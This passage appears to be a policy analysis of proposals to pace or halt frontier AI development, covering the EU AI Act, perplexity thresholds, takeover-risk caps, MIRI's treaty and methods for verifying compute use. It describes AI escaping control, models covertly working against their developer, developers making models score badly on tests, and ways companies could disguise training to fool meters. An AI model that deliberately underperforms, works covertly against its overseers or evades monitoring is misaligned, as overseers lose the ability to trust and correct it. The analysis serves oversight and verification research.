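The European Commission has the strongest powers now in force. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models do not need a licence, but they must assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. But the law applies to models on the European market, so a model used only inside an American company would largely fall outside it.

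| Design | Who decides | At which stage | Sanction | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's outline | Government, using its own or approved testers | Training, internal use and release | Blocking the step | No bill yet |
| OpenAI's ceiling | Not settled | Before each capability threshold | None named | Proposal to other developers |
| Industry standards body | The body itself | Depends on its rules | Expulsion, unless a law adds more | Proposal |
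| Frontier Act | Commerce secretary | Any stage, once the risk is imminent | Suspending or restricting development | House bill, not passed |
| California's SB 53 | The company, with the attorney general enforcing | Mainly before release | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Once a model is on the market | Restriction, withdrawal or a fine | Enforceable since August 2026 |

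Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Supporters of the Frontier Act would then have to reintroduce it in the new, Democratic-controlled Congress.

### How to measure capability

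Any rule that applies above some level of capability needs a way to measure capability. Amodei's June proposal used compute, which a company knows before it starts training. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same chips, so a fixed compute threshold gradually exempts more capable models.

The AI Futures Project suggests using something like the Epoch Capabilities Index for its proposed government tests of companies' internal models. Epoch estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, which lets it compare models that have not taken all the same tests. The AI Futures Project would also consider weighting the index towards dangerous skills such as automating AI research. That would be wise, because a model with a moderate overall score could still be extremely good at breaking into computers.

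OpenAI prefers perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Log-perplexity is the average loss over a large sample of text that the model did not see in training:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

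The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists some of OpenAI's figures for how well models predict the next token. A perfect predictor would score 0, and a model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would score 0.69. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the right token, and GPT-4 scored 0.91, or 40%. A model that scored about 0.76, or 47%, began to produce important new results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further major capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, or 50 to 51%, but does not know what they will be.

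Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that better prediction is the main source of progress in AI. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would suit a rule that makes further training depend on test results, because a company can measure it during training. But Pachocki acknowledges that it was not obvious beforehand which capabilities would appear at which score. A regulator could therefore use a perplexity threshold to decide when a model needs closer examination, but not whether it is dangerous.

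Log-perplexity is harder to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, so each token contains less information and is easier to predict. Suppose two models predict a 6,000-byte passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,040. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.58, and the second model appears to be years ahead.

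Dividing the total loss by the length of the passage in bytes solves that problem, giving both models the same score of about 0.25 bits per byte. Companies would still need to use the same text, since code, for example, is easier to predict than poetry. Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft used OpenAI's test text, with permission, and divided it into tokens the same way. It reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's own figures, which come from the company's internal code.

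A more serious problem is that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to reason and carry out tasks. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki himself lists this among the metric's weaknesses, because reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. The base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on OpenAI's graph. Yet Epoch's index rose by about 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

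Companies could also cheat. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks it would be easy to make a model's perplexity worse with hardly any loss of useful ability. Davidmanheim considers perplexity harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agrees that a company could deliberately make its model do badly on a particular text. A regulator could make this harder by keeping its text secret and running the test itself. It should also use perplexity as an early warning during training and an index of tasks once the model is finished.

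### A cap of 1% risk per month

Capability is only a rough guide to danger, so the AI Futures Project would ideally regulate risk directly. Assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over some future period would cause an existential catastrophe, such as AI permanently taking control from humanity. The government would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company. In the project's example, no company could exceed a risk of about 1% per month.

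The AI Futures Project bases the 1% monthly cap on risk on the assumption that, if companies went at full speed, AI would take a year and a half to go from automating all coding to outperforming the best human experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. With the cap in force, the United States could stay ahead of China and reduce the risk to about 40%. The project offers these figures only as an illustration. It also contrasts them with the FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure in an aircraft, which is one in a billion per flight hour. A risk of 1% per month is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and an AI takeover would be far worse than an aircraft failure.

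With three companies at the cap, the combined risk is about 3% per month, and the chance of getting through a month safely is 0.97. Over *n* months, the total risk is therefore

1 − 0.97ⁿ

After 17 months the total risk is about 40%. If the dangerous period lasts 36 months, the total is 67%, and after 46 months it reaches 75%, the same as the assumed risk at full speed. A fourth company would raise the 17-month figure to about 50%. A monthly cap therefore does not limit the total risk. If companies respond by slowing down but still take as much risk as the cap allows every month, the slowdown could leave humanity worse off.

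The 1% cap is a maximum, but it would not require the risk to fall over time. Supporters can reply that the risk should fall anyway as extra time produces better safety methods, and that is possible. A better rule would limit the total risk and divide that limit among the companies and months. For example, to keep the total at 40% over 36 months, each of three companies would have to stay below about 0.47% per month, or about 0.1% to keep the total at 10%. The regulator would also have to tighten the limits whenever another company joined or the dangerous period lasted longer than expected.

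The obvious objection is that nobody can estimate these risks. AI has never taken over the world, so assessors have no past cases to count. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The average is 3.7%, so the company fails. If the government replaced the most worried assessor with someone who said 1%, the average would fall to 0.7% and the company would pass, even though its models hadn't changed. Companies would therefore lobby hard over the choice of assessors.

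One reply is that engineers already estimate the chance of accidents that have never happened. For a nuclear reactor, they divide a meltdown into steps, such as a pump failing and then its backup failing, and estimate the chance of each from tests and experience. Assessors could do some of this for AI, for example by measuring how often a monitoring system misses a staged attempt to steal a model's weights. But they have no comparable way to measure how likely the model is to attempt such a theft, and much of the disagreement is about that likelihood.

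Another reply is that a regulator who refuses to give a number still has to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and an explicit estimate at least lets other people see and challenge its assumptions. This is a good reason to publish estimates and use them to compare safeguards, but it does not justify letting the difference between 0.9% and 1.1% decide whether a company may continue. For now, a gate would be better justified if it depended mainly on conditions that people can test, such as whether outside experts can get past the controls.

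The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that a company could keep its risk low this month while neglecting the research it would need to control much stronger models later, so the government might have to require that research separately. It adds that judgments about risk give officials more room for abuse than a compute limit that applies equally to everyone, because a hostile administration could demand far more evidence from a company it disliked. Amodei would limit the power to block models to the four risks he names and add protections against political favouritism, but he has not described those protections in detail.

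Finally, strong evidence of safety might be impossible to get. Stein-Perlman argues that we have no way to get it, even if continuing is safe, and that we are unlikely to find one soon. If so, a strict requirement would amount to a ban with no end date. Some supporters would accept that, since a developer who cannot show that a powerful system is safe arguably should not build it. But a company that had expected to pass would lobby for an easier test, and a government that had promised the requirement would be under pressure to lower its standard until some company passed.

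## The case for halting development of superintelligence

Advocates of a halt think slowing development would mostly delay a disaster. They want governments to agree on a ban before any company gets close to superintelligence, and they prefer an explicit ban to an evidence requirement that no company could meet.

### The argument and who rejects it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has made the case in most detail and has written a treaty to go with it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue roughly as follows:

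1. AI companies may soon build superintelligence, and it could escape human control.
2. Nobody knows a method that would reliably prevent this.
3. Humanity could not recover from the failure.
4. Developing AI more slowly does not by itself supply the missing method.
5. Therefore, nobody should build superintelligence until the method exists.

The claim that no method exists for controlling a superintelligence rests on two facts about current models. Developers do not write a model's goals into it, and nobody can reliably tell from its weights how it will act in a new situation. Scher and colleagues add that companies have not solved much easier problems, such as stopping users from tricking a model into giving forbidden answers. This is good evidence that current methods are unreliable, but weaker evidence that no better method will arrive in time.

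Scher and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. These estimates are opinions, but the argument depends only on the chance being too large to accept, and Scher and colleagues think 10% is far too large.

President Trump denies that AI could escape control. On 22 September he told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence", though Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* suggests he did not know the word had a technical meaning. Narayanan and Kapoor have more considered reasons for rejecting the idea of AI as a superintelligent species.

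People who rely on defences and repair must argue that the failure would not be permanent. Toner does not make this claim, because she doubts that adaptation would help much against AI systems that take control. Scher and colleagues add that defenders could lose even if they have the long-run advantage, because attackers may get powerful AI before defenders finish securing the targeted systems.

Amodei accepts the danger but believes that people can build AI safely. According to Common Dreams, he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. He expects researchers to find the missing safety method while they work on more capable models, so he rejects the claim that slowing down would not produce it. OpenAI's plan to raise its capability limits as safety techniques improve depends on the same hope.

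Some researchers hope that AI models will do much of this safety research themselves. Scher and colleagues reply that early models may be too weak to solve the problem, and that stronger ones would be dangerous to build. Researchers would also have to trust the models, or find a way to get honest work out of models they did not trust. They concede that the plan might work, but call it an irresponsible gamble.

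However, a halt does not supply the method either. Researchers would have to find it by studying models about as capable as today's. They might learn as little about superintelligence from these models as Amodei thinks they could learn about current risks from the models of 2023. Someone who accepts this can still prefer a halt, but should expect it to last a long time.

### What the treaty would require

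The United States and China would lead the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if American companies paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the two countries paused, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up. The two countries would form an executive council, which could later add members, and a technical body would run the inspections.

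The treaty limits training by the amount of compute used:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing, and it may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the technical body makes an exception, for example for medicine or self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model made before the treaty | Banned above 10²³ FLOP |

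The main limit is low enough that nobody could train a new general-purpose model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Companies could keep running their existing models, including much larger ones. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but capability is too hard to predict before training.

Members would have 120 days to place every large cluster of AI chips in a facility open to inspection. A cluster would count as large if it were more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, the banned level. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would pass that level in under three hours, so inspectors would have to watch big data centres continuously. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose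 use inspectors could not verify. Members would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

Compute limits alone would not work for long. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and someone could then train it on 16 chips in a week without permission. A single discovery can also bring a large reduction. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven.

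The draft treaty therefore also restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose models, ways to train a model on scattered chips, and more efficient AI chips. Members would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited parts of this work. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and track where they worked. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal if it did not make AI more capable in general.

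Countries outside the treaty would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, though they could still rent monitored chips in member countries. If there were credible evidence that any country was trying to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Members would have promised not to retaliate against a proportionate strike, but non-members would not, so attacking a nuclear-armed non-member could start a catastrophic war. Scher and colleagues reply that making the threat explicit reduces the chance that anyone will have to carry it out. The treaty forbids members to use such attacks to annex territory or change a government.

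The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues has no end date. They suggest that governments might lift its restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving problems, experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence, and governments could prevent misuse. A single, internationally monitored project might then build superintelligence. But meeting these conditions would not end the treaty automatically, and changing its text would require the agreement of the whole council, so either the United States or China could keep it in force.

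A country could leave with a year's notice, but during that year it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Members could still attack it later if it tried to build superintelligence.

### Building an off switch first

Six months before the treaty, MIRI's researchers had published a less immediate plan. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compared four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and rated the risks of each:

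| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian rule or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Off switch and halt:** countries build the means to stop AI development, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| **US national project:** the US government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| **Light touch:** companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
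| **Threat of sabotage:** countries hold each other back by threatening to attack AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the researchers' own judgments, and their rating of the risk of war under a halt as low looks optimistic. The treaty also relies on threats of sabotage, so the risk would be low only if nearly every country able to build advanced AI had joined.

Winter and Bullock want something close to an off switch, and someone could support building one without wanting to use it. Scher and colleagues think waiting to use it is a mistake, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control what people do with it as well as what models they train. That requires much more intrusive monitoring.

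*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes another design for the switch, the "Compute Pause Button". It combines chips that cannot take part in a training run above a set limit, a worldwide register of their owners, and controls on their production and export. These measures are meant to make a forbidden run technically impossible as well as illegal. MIRI's treaty starts with human inspectors because secure controls on chips may take years to develop.

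The Pause Button has no restrictions on research like those in the treaty. Instead, Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts lower the compute limit whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than before. This would burden researchers much less, but the limit would keep falling, and after enough progress it would apply to ordinary computers.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

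On 3 September 2026 Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). On 23 September he and Greg Casar presented the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

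A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Its chances looked poor in a Republican Congress and are better in the next one, although Trump could veto it.

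The department's duties would include supervising the destruction of any superintelligence. If the argument for the ban is right, an order to destroy one would probably come too late. Most of the protection would therefore come from the pause on advanced AI, and the pause's effect would depend on the rules for ending it.

Sanders had already introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate in March. It would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. The ban would also cover upgrades, according to Legisletter's *S. 4214*. It would apply to sites used for AI at scale, and to sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips tend to need. Twenty megawatts could run about 14,000 H100s, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling.

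A ban on building data centres is easy to enforce because they are hard to hide. But it limits only the growth of American compute. A company could still train a more capable model in its existing data centres, or build new ones abroad. The ban would also hold back hospitals and banks that only wanted to use existing models. Some towns have passed their own moratoria, such as the one-year ban that St. Charles, Missouri, adopted in 2025, but usually because of concerns about electricity, water and noise.

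### A system that is superhuman only at mathematics

The wording of a ban determines whether it would cover, for example, a model that can prove theorems no mathematician can but is worse than people at most other work. Sanders and Casar, the sponsors of the American bill, changed their wording in September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from 3 September, sets a much lower threshold for what the ban would cover than their release of 23 September.

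| Proposal | What it covers | The mathematics model |
|---|---|---|
| Bill, 3 September | AI that matches or exceeds people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so | Possibly banned, since mathematics contains many kinds of task |
| Bill, 23 September | AI that exceeds people "across most domains" | Not banned as superintelligence |
| MIRI's treaty | AI superhuman enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | Not superintelligence, but training it above 10²⁴ FLOP would need an exception |
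| Compute Pause Button | Any training run above a compute limit | Depends only on the compute used |

Both versions of the bill would also ban systems able to disempower humanity. This ban might cover the mathematics model if, for example, it could break the encryption that protects banks and armies.

The objection that such definitions are too broad was strong against the first version, because a chatbot already on sale arguably matches people at a broad range of tasks. The second version is better, but someone still has to list the domains and decide whether "human" means an average person or the best expert. The treaty mostly avoids the problem by presuming that anyone who breaks its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. This rule is easier to enforce, but it would also cover many harmless projects, so it would need generous exceptions.

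### Surveillance, secret projects and lost benefits

A government that tracks chips and researchers could abuse that power. Scher and colleagues accept this but think the present course is worse, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. That comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away or impossible, the surveillance would protect people from very little.

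Secret projects are a harder problem. Intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, but Scher and colleagues are unsure whether they could find one with 1,000. At the speeds they assume, 1,000 chips could complete a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. The treaty leaves a margin for undetected cheating by setting its limit well below the level they expect to be dangerous. A run a hundred times larger would take the same chips more than three years. The treaty would also give whistleblowers asylum.

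But a surprise inspection would need the approval of every member of the council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centre. Each would have to rely on its spies to check on the other, though refusing an inspection would at least raise suspicion.

Amodei also objects that a halt would give up great benefits, and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Advocates of a halt answer the concern about authoritarian states by insisting that China join. They concede that people would lose whatever benefits only a more capable general model could provide, though people could still use today's models and develop specialised ones.

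The treaty's critics can also say that there is no realistic way to end it, since researchers would have to show that a method works on superintelligence before anyone had built one. Scher and colleagues reply that governments can always end a long halt early. They think even five years might reduce the risk substantially, but do not want to promise that five years will be enough. They also admit that leaders might have to choose between the risk of a secret project and the risk of ending the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

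### What the public wants

Polls in the United States have found that more people support a pause in AI development than oppose it, but the margin depends on the question. In early April 2023, YouGov told about 20,800 American adults that technology leaders had called for a pause, then asked whether they would support stopping some kinds of AI development for six months, and 69% said yes. Later that month, the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed about 2,400 adults on a pause in AI research, using more neutral wording and including a neutral answer option. In that poll, 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed it.

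The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. It reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until someone had proved it safe and controllable, or should never exist. That figure combines people who would accept superhuman AI after such proof with people who want a permanent ban, so it doesn't measure how many support Sanders and Casar. All three polls predate the Hugging Face attack, and none included a question about a treaty that countries might enforce with air strikes.

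## Can limits on AI development be checked?

A limit on AI development, whether a 90-day wait or a worldwide ban, works only if somebody can tell when a company breaks it. How hard that is depends on what an inspector has to observe. Enforcing MIRI's limit on large clusters requires finding and counting chips, while enforcing Amodei's waiting period requires knowing which model did a piece of research. The table is ordered from easiest to check to hardest.

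| What the inspector must know | Rule that needs it | How to find out | State of the methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many chips a company has | Limit on chips or data centres | Sales records, a chip register, satellite images | Records and images exist; a worldwide register is a proposal |
| How much computing they did | Limit on the size of a training run | Power meters, operators' logs | Meters and logs exist; secure counters on chips are mostly designs |
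| What the computing was for | Minimum share for customers | Network traffic, re-running samples of the work | Mostly designs, with some early prototypes |
| Which model did the work | Waiting period or model-age rule | Access logs, fingerprints of model weights, interviews | Companies keep logs; outside access to them is at the pilot stage |
| What a model can do | Capability threshold | Tests, and extra training to reveal hidden skills | In use, but developers can make a model score badly |

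### Counting chips and measuring power

A chip register would start at the factory, where each advanced chip gets a serial number. Every later owner would have to report buying, selling or scrapping it. Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose requiring sellers to check who their customers are, and verifying where chips are after the sale.

Manufacturers know who first buys their chips, but they can lose track of a chip when someone resells it. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their middle estimate was 140,000. If those were all H100s working together, they could finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's proposed treaty, in about two hours.

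Timing a chip's reply to a signal from a computer at a known location can help to show where the chip is. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of that computer, provided nobody has copied the secret key that identifies the chip. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software of this kind. The Chip Security Act would require location checks on advanced chips that American companies export. According to thezvi, Amodei supports this bill and two others on chips.

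Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much electricity and cooling. Epoch AI estimates their capacity from building permits and satellite images of the cooling equipment. But this works much better for big sites than small ones. A site with 100,000 H100 chips draws about 140 megawatts, while one with 1,000 draws about 1.4 megawatts, roughly as much as 1,100 American homes. The smaller site could be inside an ordinary factory.

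Once inspectors know how many chips a site has and how long they ran, they can work out the most computing the site could have done. For example, 10,000 H100s doing about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second each would do 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days. That is 26 times the treaty's limit, but the operator could say that it had run a hundred small jobs, each under the limit. Inspectors cannot settle the question from power readings alone, because chips can run near full power whether they are training one large model or processing customers' requests.

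### Telling training from serving customers

Traffic between chips is more informative. In a large training run, each group of chips processes part of the data and calculates changes to the model's weights. The groups exchange these changes before the next step, which produces regular bursts of traffic across the whole cluster and often a matching rhythm in its power use. When a company uses the chips to serve customers, each group holds its own copy of the model and answers requests separately, so there is little traffic between groups. The answers are sent outside the data center, and the load rises and falls with the working day.

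IFP describes metering devices that would record a few such signals, including power draw, without letting sensitive data leave the site. The devices would have the most difficulty with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Much of that computing goes into producing text, which is also what a model does for customers, so the two are hard to tell apart. A company could also disguise its training by adding artificial traffic or changing the timing. A meter's accuracy on undisguised workloads would therefore be weak evidence of how well it would work against a company trying to fool it.

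Mechanisms built into chips could provide better evidence. Nvidia already sells chips with Confidential Computing, a feature that keeps data encrypted and lets a chip sign a statement that it is genuine and running approved firmware. Designers also want chips that count their own operations, stop working unless a regulator renews their licence, or connect at high speed only to a fixed group of other chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that these hardware changes are not ready to deploy. Even if they were, companies would keep using older chips for years, which is another reason for MIRI's treaty to start with human inspectors.

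IFP also describes spot checks. The company would keep a sealed record of each job, including the model, the input and the output. An inspector would pick jobs at random and have a secure computer run them again to see whether the results match. If a fraction *f* of the records are false and the inspector checks *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of records are false, 300 spot checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. This calculation assumes that re-running a job always exposes a false record, but the same job can give slightly different results on different hardware, so inspectors would have to tolerate small mismatches. Spot checks also cannot find work on chips that the company never declared, or show that the customer in the record was real.

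### Which model did the work, and what it can do

Inspectors need to identify models to enforce a waiting period or an age rule. They can compute a cryptographic fingerprint of a model's weights, a short code that changes if even one number in the weights changes. The company would register the fingerprint when it finished training, and its systems would log which fingerprint each research job used. This works well for a fixed list of permitted models. It is less useful when a company adjusts its models every week, because a new fingerprint shows that the model changed but not how much it improved.

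A researcher could also get around the logs by asking the newest model for advice in a part of the company where its use was legal, then typing that advice into an approved system. Inspectors would probably learn of this only from the people involved, so whistleblowers are more useful here than for counting chips. Many engineers would notice if a banned model were doing the company's research, but to report it they would need to know whom to tell and trust that they would keep their jobs.

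A model's abilities are the hardest thing to check, because a bad score on a test does not prove that the model lacks the skill. Inspectors have to try different instructions, better software tools and extra training before they conclude that a skill is missing.

### The AI Verification Consortium

IFP lists technologies for checking how others use their chips, but says that none is mature and that most of the promising ones lack a working prototype. It counts barely 50 people worldwide working on the problem, and calls that count optimistic. It proposes an AI Verification Consortium, in which CAISI, AI companies and philanthropists would decide what they need to verify and by when, then pay for the tools.

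Hardware is a large part of the expense. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a cluster suitable for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions. The consortium would get companies to donate equipment and let researchers tamper with it. It would also coordinate a pilot data centre to test whether all the parts work together at a reasonable cost.

The best part of the plan is a contest in which teams try to cheat on agreements and catch each other cheating. Each team would get a small computing cluster, using less than a megawatt, and would sign mock agreements with the others about how to use it. Teams could win prizes by breaking an agreement without getting caught or by proving that another team had broken one. The contest would measure error rates under something like real conditions, although the teams would have far fewer chips, and less money at stake,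 than an AI company or a government.

### Embedded evaluators since September

Until such tools exist, much of the evidence has to come from people inside the companies. In September Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, like that of bank supervisors who work inside banks. He called this the key step for verifying any promise to pace development. Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

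Outsiders had already worked at OpenAI on narrower terms. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days there investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's monitoring system in a three-week pilot. Soni and Mehraj's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI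 had redacted.

Anthropic has since given METR much better access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

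Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs approval to publish. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to do evaluations and also runs a joint business group with it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which evaluators argued against this kind of commercial tie.

METR's November study of research speed at Anthropic, which was separate from the embedded programme, shows what an outsider with good access can find. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR read both the public and private versions of the company's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated how much AI development was accelerating. METR also learned when Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models, information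 an inspector would need to enforce a waiting period.

The public could check very little of this because of Anthropic's redactions. METR had kept the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted information, and it published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Infobae, readers still have to trust METR's judgment more than is ideal.

OpenAI's first agreements, announced on 16 November, are further from what Altman promised. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with its own task:

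- Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working there for four months.
- METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning.
- Transluce will review the company's alignment tests, in a pilot that Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* puts at six weeks.
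- Goodfire will examine the insides of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Depending on the task, assessors can see OpenAI's model checkpoints, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has refused. These rules would make it hard for Apollo to hear from whistleblowers, who need to speak without the company knowing.

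thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. This is the biggest gap for pacing, because a promise to slow down would be one of those commitments. thezvi also says OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration. All three regard the new programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

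### Checking that 70% of compute serves customers

The AI Futures Project's rule that at least 70% of a company's compute must serve outside customers is a demanding test of these methods. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, or 2.4 million chip-hours a day. It must use 1.68 million of them for customers. Auditors would need:

- purchase, rental and electricity records for every data centre the company uses, to establish the total;
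- logs from the software that assigns jobs to chips;
- fingerprints of the models that ran, to match them with the ones on sale;
- bills and payments, with checks on a sample of free accounts;
- measurements of how many tokens a chip can produce in an hour with each model.

The last of these lets auditors compare the chip-hours a company says it spent serving customers with the output those customers received. Suppose a company attributes 1.68 million chip-hours a day, or 70% of its compute, to customers. If a chip can produce 2 million tokens an hour, those chip-hours should produce about 3.4 trillion tokens. If customers received only 2.35 trillion, serving them would have taken about 1.18 million chip-hours, or 49% of the company's compute. The other 21% might have gone to research.

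The company could reply that its chips process only 1.4 million tokens an hour, which would make the records match. Auditors would have to measure the speed themselves, and it varies with the length of customers' questions and how busy the system is. They could probably distinguish a company at 70% from one at 40%, but not from one at 65%. Regulators could allow for this by requiring a higher share than they need.

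METR's current access at Anthropic would not be enough for this audit because it excludes customer data and model architecture. Auditors may need customer data to show that customers are real, and knowing the architecture helps them estimate how fast a chip should work.

Even with complete records, a company could hide research by routing it through a friendly firm or through free accounts used by its own software. It could also test experimental models on real customers, so that the same computing served both the public and its research. Payments can expose the friendly firm, and unusual patterns of use can expose the false accounts. The experiments are harder to stop because companies normally improve their products by watching how people use them.

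### Trade secrets, national security and scattered training

Companies worry that evaluators will take secrets to competitors, but evaluators often need those secrets as evidence. For example, how fast a company's models improve may depend on a training method that rivals would like to copy. Anthropic gave this reason for redacting much of METR's study.

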